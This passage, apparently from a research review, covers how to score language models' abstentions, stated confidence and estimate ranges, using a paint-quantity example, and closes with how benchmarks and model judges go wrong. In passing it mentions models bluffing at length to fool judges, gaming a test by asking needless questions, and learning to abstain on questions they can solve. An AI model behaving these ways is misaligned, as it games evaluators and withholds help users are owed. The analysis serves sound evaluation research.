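Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. As with the λ/(1 + λ) threshold described earlier, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Setting t to zero gives ordinary accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that this scoring rule is another form of Chow's rule from 1970.

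Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty with each question, as some school exams do, which they call an open rubric. Without it, a model that rarely guesses does best under a high penalty and one that often guesses does best under a low penalty, so the ranking depends on a penalty that the models weren't given. With it, the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They also want to add these instructions to popular existing tests, whose results developers can't easily ignore.

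The 2026 version tests this on SimpleQA with four leading models. To reduce errors, the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 under ordinary accuracy, but raised it from 0.46 to 0.55 with an announced penalty of 1 point. The other three models showed the same pattern.

However, the method also raised Gemini's score, from 0.43 to 0.52, under an unannounced penalty of 1 point, so a penalty can reward caution without being announced. Announcing it lets a test check whether the model adapts to the stakes. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero when it answered in the usual way, so it would have done better by never answering.

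### Replies to the proposal

A model can abstain often under an announced penalty without adjusting to the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four small open models. With the target at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

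Some decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's belief about a question stays the same, it shouldn't decline at a target of 50% and then answer at 90%. In the worst case, a model broke this rule on 40% of the questions. The models' decisions hardly changed with the target even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

Moon therefore recommends that tests report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the target, and which questions it answers. This seems right, since a single average would have made the "I abstain" line look like a great success. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, though, and the four leading models in the SimpleQA test did respond to the penalty. Eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters responded only slightly in Moon's test.

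A program, rather than the model, can apply the target. When Moon compared each model's corrected confidence with the target, the share of questions answered fell as the target rose, as it should, from 46% to 17% to 4%. But when the correction was learned on one set of trivia questions and used on another, the system scored lower at the 75% target than it would have by never answering.

Announcing the penalty also makes a test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues accept, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer from a company's documents. It deducts 4 points for an error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%, but doesn't tell the products about the penalty. This measures what customers will experience. It can't show whether a product would behave differently if told that errors were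 penalized, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

Using the rule as a reward in training may also lead a model to stop answering questions it can still solve. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that this could happen within ten training steps. Once a model almost always abstains, it gives too few answers for the reward to reinforce the correct ones. Training the model to report its confidence every time avoided this, and improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

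Developers may also have commercial reasons to ignore the proposal. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that it could greatly increase costs, and that users could leave a chatbot that keeps expressing doubt. His objection concerns the business case rather than the scoring rule, and it is weaker for questions about quantities, where a chatbot can express doubt and still give a formula or a range.

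### Scoring stated confidence

If a reply includes a numerical confidence level, a test can score that number directly. A good scoring rule for this is strictly proper, which *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines in the usual way: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. The standard example is the Brier score, −(r − ω)², where r is the reported probability and ω is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

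Suppose a chatbot assigns a 50% probability to "9 litres" being right. If it reports 50%, it scores −0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. If it exaggerates its confidence and reports 90%, it scores −0.01 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for a lower average of −0.41.

But a model can get a good score for confidence while giving useless answers. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, which some tests report as a sign of invented answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* suggests publishing a proper score for confidence next to the penalty-based score and the abstention rate, with separate results for easy and hard problems.

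### Scoring ranges and distributions

Right-or-wrong grading treats an estimate of 9.5 litres as no better than one of 90 if the true figure is 9. If ranges are scored by how often they contain the true figure, a model could get exactly 90% coverage by giving an absurdly wide range nine times in ten and a uselessly narrow one the rest of the time.

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, closes this loophole by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from L to U and a true value y, it is

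(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end, if y lies outside)

where α is the chance of a miss that the range is supposed to allow. A 90% range has α = 0.1, so every litre by which it misses costs 20 points. Lower scores are better.

With the usual probabilities for the living room (25% for 6 litres, 50% for 9 and 25% for 12), the range "6 to 12 litres" always contains the truth, so it scores its width, 6. The range "8 to 10 litres" has a width of 2, but half the time it misses by 2 litres, which adds 40 points. Its expected score is 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 22. A plain "9 litres", treated as a range with no width, misses by 3 litres half the time, so its expected score is 30.

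The result depends on the confidence level. For a 50% range, α is 0.5 and the penalty for missing by a litre is only 4 points, so all three replies have the same expected score of 6. A test therefore has to give the model the confidence level, which determines how wide the range should be.

Epstein and colleagues used this score for their Fermi questions, measuring distances in powers of ten. At the 90% level, the wider ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities scored 33.3, worse than the 27.9 for its written ranges, because the extra width raised the score more than the avoided misses lowered it. At the 99% level, where the penalty for a miss is ten times as large, the wider ranges scored better, 191 compared with 238.

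A test that mixes units has to rescale the errors before averaging them, or compare ratios, as scoring by powers of ten does. Otherwise, an error of 3 litres of paint would barely affect the average alongside an error of a million pennies. Like squared error, the interval score penalises too much paint and too little equally.

If a model instead gives a full probability distribution, the continuous ranked probability score measures how far that distribution is from the truth. For every possible value, it takes the probability the model gave to the answer being at or below that value and compares it with 1 if the true answer is at or below the value, or 0 if it isn't. It then squares the differences and adds them up along the whole scale. Probability placed far from the truth worsens the score more than probability placed nearby. If the model gives a single number with no uncertainty, the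 score is the size of the error.

In the paint example, a model that gave the three probabilities correctly would have an expected score of 1.1 litres, while one that put all the probability on 9 litres would score 1.5. Lower is again better. The first model does better because it gets some credit when the room needs 6 or 12 litres.

### The paint replies under each rule

The table shows the expected score of each reply, using the same probabilities as before. A dash means that the rule doesn't cover that kind of reply.

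| Reply | Right or wrong | Target t = 0.5 | Target t = 0.75 | Interval score, α = 0.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9 litres" | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 30 |
| "About 9 litres, for 45 square metres of wall" | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 30 |
| "6 to 12 litres" | – | – | – | 6 |
| "8 to 10 litres" | – | – | – | 22 |
| "Wall area divided by 5" | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| "What is the area of the walls?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
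| "I can't say" | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Since "9 litres" is right half the time, it scores zero on average at a target of 50%. At 75%, it gains 1 point or loses 3, an average loss of 1. The target therefore correctly discourages a bare number when mistakes are serious, but it doesn't help a model choose what to do instead. The formula, the question and "I can't say" all score zero, although the first two could lead the user to the right amount of paint.

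The formula's score of zero also assumes that the grader counts it as an abstention. A grader who counted it as a wrong answer would deduct 1 or 3 points. A grader who checks only the number would score an estimate the same whether or not it states its assumption. One who reads the whole sentence could mark an estimate with a stated assumption correct whatever the size of the room.

Scoring replies this way also requires a real room to compare the answer with. Most tests of missing premises have no such room and count every definite number as wrong, so "9 litres" would score −1 at the 50% target and −3 at the 75% target. A model would learn from such a test never to estimate, even when it has accurate information about the typical size of a living room.

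Kalai and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe right, wrong and "I don't know" as an incomplete set of categories, and mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to express doubt. Their rule also doesn't cover errors that depend on facts outside the prompt, such as when somebody asks about phones but means landlines. The paint question has the same problem, since nobody can tell from its wording alone whether "9 litres" is right.

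### What a complete test would need

Nobody has yet published a test that scores all the replies fairly. The needs in the table are based on the strengths and gaps of existing tests, and no research group has proposed them as a package.

| Need | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each question in a complete and an incomplete version | AbstentionBench's school maths, TreeCut, the problems of Fan and colleagues | Everyday questions, and a realistic share of incomplete ones |
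| A simulated user who answers at a cost | Berant and colleagues, Dong and colleagues | Users who have to measure something or don't know |
| Varied stakes | The announced penalties of Kalai and colleagues | Stakes that the model has to infer, and errors of different sizes |
| Credit for correct formulas | The Missing-Premise Benchmark, with its fixed ranking of replies | A check that the formula gives the right numbers |
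| Penalties for needless questions | The rewards in CIGAsk and in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop game | Penalties that reflect the user's actual effort |

Existing work meets the need for pairs of complete and underspecified questions better than it meets the other needs, at least for school problems. The complete version of the paint question would give the wall area, the number of coats and the coverage. A model should then answer "9 litres" without asking about the walls.

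Formulas are also easy to check without a model judge. A program can put several wall areas into the formula and compare the results with the right answers. The correct formula, "wall area divided by 5", gives 6, 9 and 12 litres for areas of 30, 45 and 60 square metres. A reply that leaves out the second coat and gives "wall area divided by 10" would produce 3, 4.5 and 6. A test that rewards any reply containing a variable could miss this mistake.

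The simulated user needs a real room and a price for each request. If the model asks a question, the user would give the area and the model would reply again, so the test could score the final result. With the costs used earlier, a bare "9 litres" would lose the user £15 on average, a question or formula would lose £5, and declining would lose £30 if the user then buys 12 litres to be safe.

Scoring the outcome this way puts every reply on one scale. It also removes the need for a special penalty for needless questions, because a question that doesn't improve the purchase takes the user's time and gains nothing. Ask2Decide comes fairly close, with a regret measure in which each fact's value depends on its effect on the plan, but its agents have to submit a plan and can't offer a formula.

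A test could vary the stakes by omitting the same number from a question about paint and one about medicine. It should sometimes state the consequences of a mistake and sometimes leave the model to infer them, since Moon and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* show that the two versions measure different abilities. The test should report results separately for each level of stakes. Otherwise, if a model always asks, its good results on doses could mask its poor handling of paint.

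A model could game even this test by asking about everything if the penalty for each question were too small, as in the guessing games where asking 20 questions every time slightly beat a careful method. The designers would also have to choose the penalties, and users differ in how much they mind getting up to measure a wall. Publishing scores for several sets of penalties would show whether the ranking of models depends on that choice.

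### When the judge is wrong

Most tests rely on a model judge to sort replies, and its errors can make the difference between two models look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge misreads 12% of abstentions as answers and 12% of answers as abstentions, in line with the 88% accuracy of AbstentionBench's judge. Two models that abstain on 70% and 50% of the questions would then appear to abstain on about 65% and 50%, which shrinks the gap between them by about a quarter.

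Penalties for wrong answers magnify judging errors. At a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so marking a right answer wrong lowers the score by 10 points. A perfect model would average 0.8 points per answer if 2% of its answers were mismarked, and zero if 10% were, the same as a model that never answered. Errors in the test's answer key have the same effect, so a test with high penalties needs unusually clean data.

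Model judges' errors can also favour long answers. Kalai and colleagues mention that these judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even on maths problems, which would reward a model for bluffing at length.

A model can score replies more reliably than simple rules. Moon compared graders with human labels on 240 replies. The main model judge agreed with the labels on 97% of them, while a program that looked for known answers and for abstention phrases in the first sentence agreed on 84%. Many replies abstained without saying so at the start. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of the replies as abstentions, while the program counted 1%.

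A test could avoid this problem by making every model label its reply as an answer, a formula, a question or an abstention. But labels can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure, as the jump from 20% to 91% in Moon's experiment shows. In another of Moon's tests, a model trained to follow confidence targets answered 1% of the questions at the 75% target, but more than 93% with the added line "Keep your reply to a few words".

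It is safer to let models reply freely, check numbers and formulas with a program, and use a judge only for the rest. People should then label a random sample of replies for each model and reply type, because a judge that is accurate on average may still confuse stated assumptions with caveats. Scoring the replies with a second judge can show which rankings depend on the choice of judge.
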